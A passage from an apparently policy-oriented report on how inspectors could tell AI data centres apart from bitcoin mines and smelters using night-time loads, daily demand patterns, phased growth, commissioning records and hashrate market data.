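In Texas, inspectors should compare sites by their night-time loads, because mines often switch off on hot afternoons. Daily patterns can also help to identify inference, though not training, because a regular weekday peak would suggest that a site serves human users. Meier and colleagues cite an ERCOT analysis in which the load of cloud computing data centres followed the grid's daily demand, while that of data storage centres varied less.

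### How a site grows

AI data centres often open in large phases. Epoch AI forecast that the first phase of one of Microsoft's Fairwater sites would start in March 2026 and that the whole site would be running by September 2027. Tests before opening may also be visible in the load record. At one data centre in the ESIG survey, staff ran all the servers at full load and then idled them together.

Mines can grow in smaller steps, since some consist of self-contained containers delivered by truck. Smelter operators start cells one at a time or in small groups. In the earlier example of a 200 MW potline, each cell would add about 1.6 MW, so the load should climb gradually.

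Commissioning records are useful, but the pattern they show is easy to imitate, because an AI company could switch on its racks a few megawatts at a time. The records may also not show upgrades. A miner who replaces S19K Pros with S21 XPs can make 70% more guesses with the same power, and an AI company can install faster chips without raising its total demand.

Inspectors can also compare a site's growth with that of the bitcoin mining market. VanEck, an investment firm with holdings in bitcoin, reported that the bitcoin network's computing rate was still 13.2% below its peak 187 days after November 2025, the longest and deepest sustained fall in the industry's history. The 11 largest US public miners cut their computing rate by about 7 million terahashes (trillion guesses) a second in the first quarter of 2026 as they moved power capacity to AI tenants. At 21.1 joules per terahash, Riot's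 earlier fleet average, that is about 150 MW of mining.

A declared mine that added 100 MW during this decline would stand out, though a miner with very cheap electricity might have had good reason to expand. The inspector could compare the owner's delivery records with the steps in the load. For example, a 10 MW step should match the arrival of about 2,700 S21 XPs.
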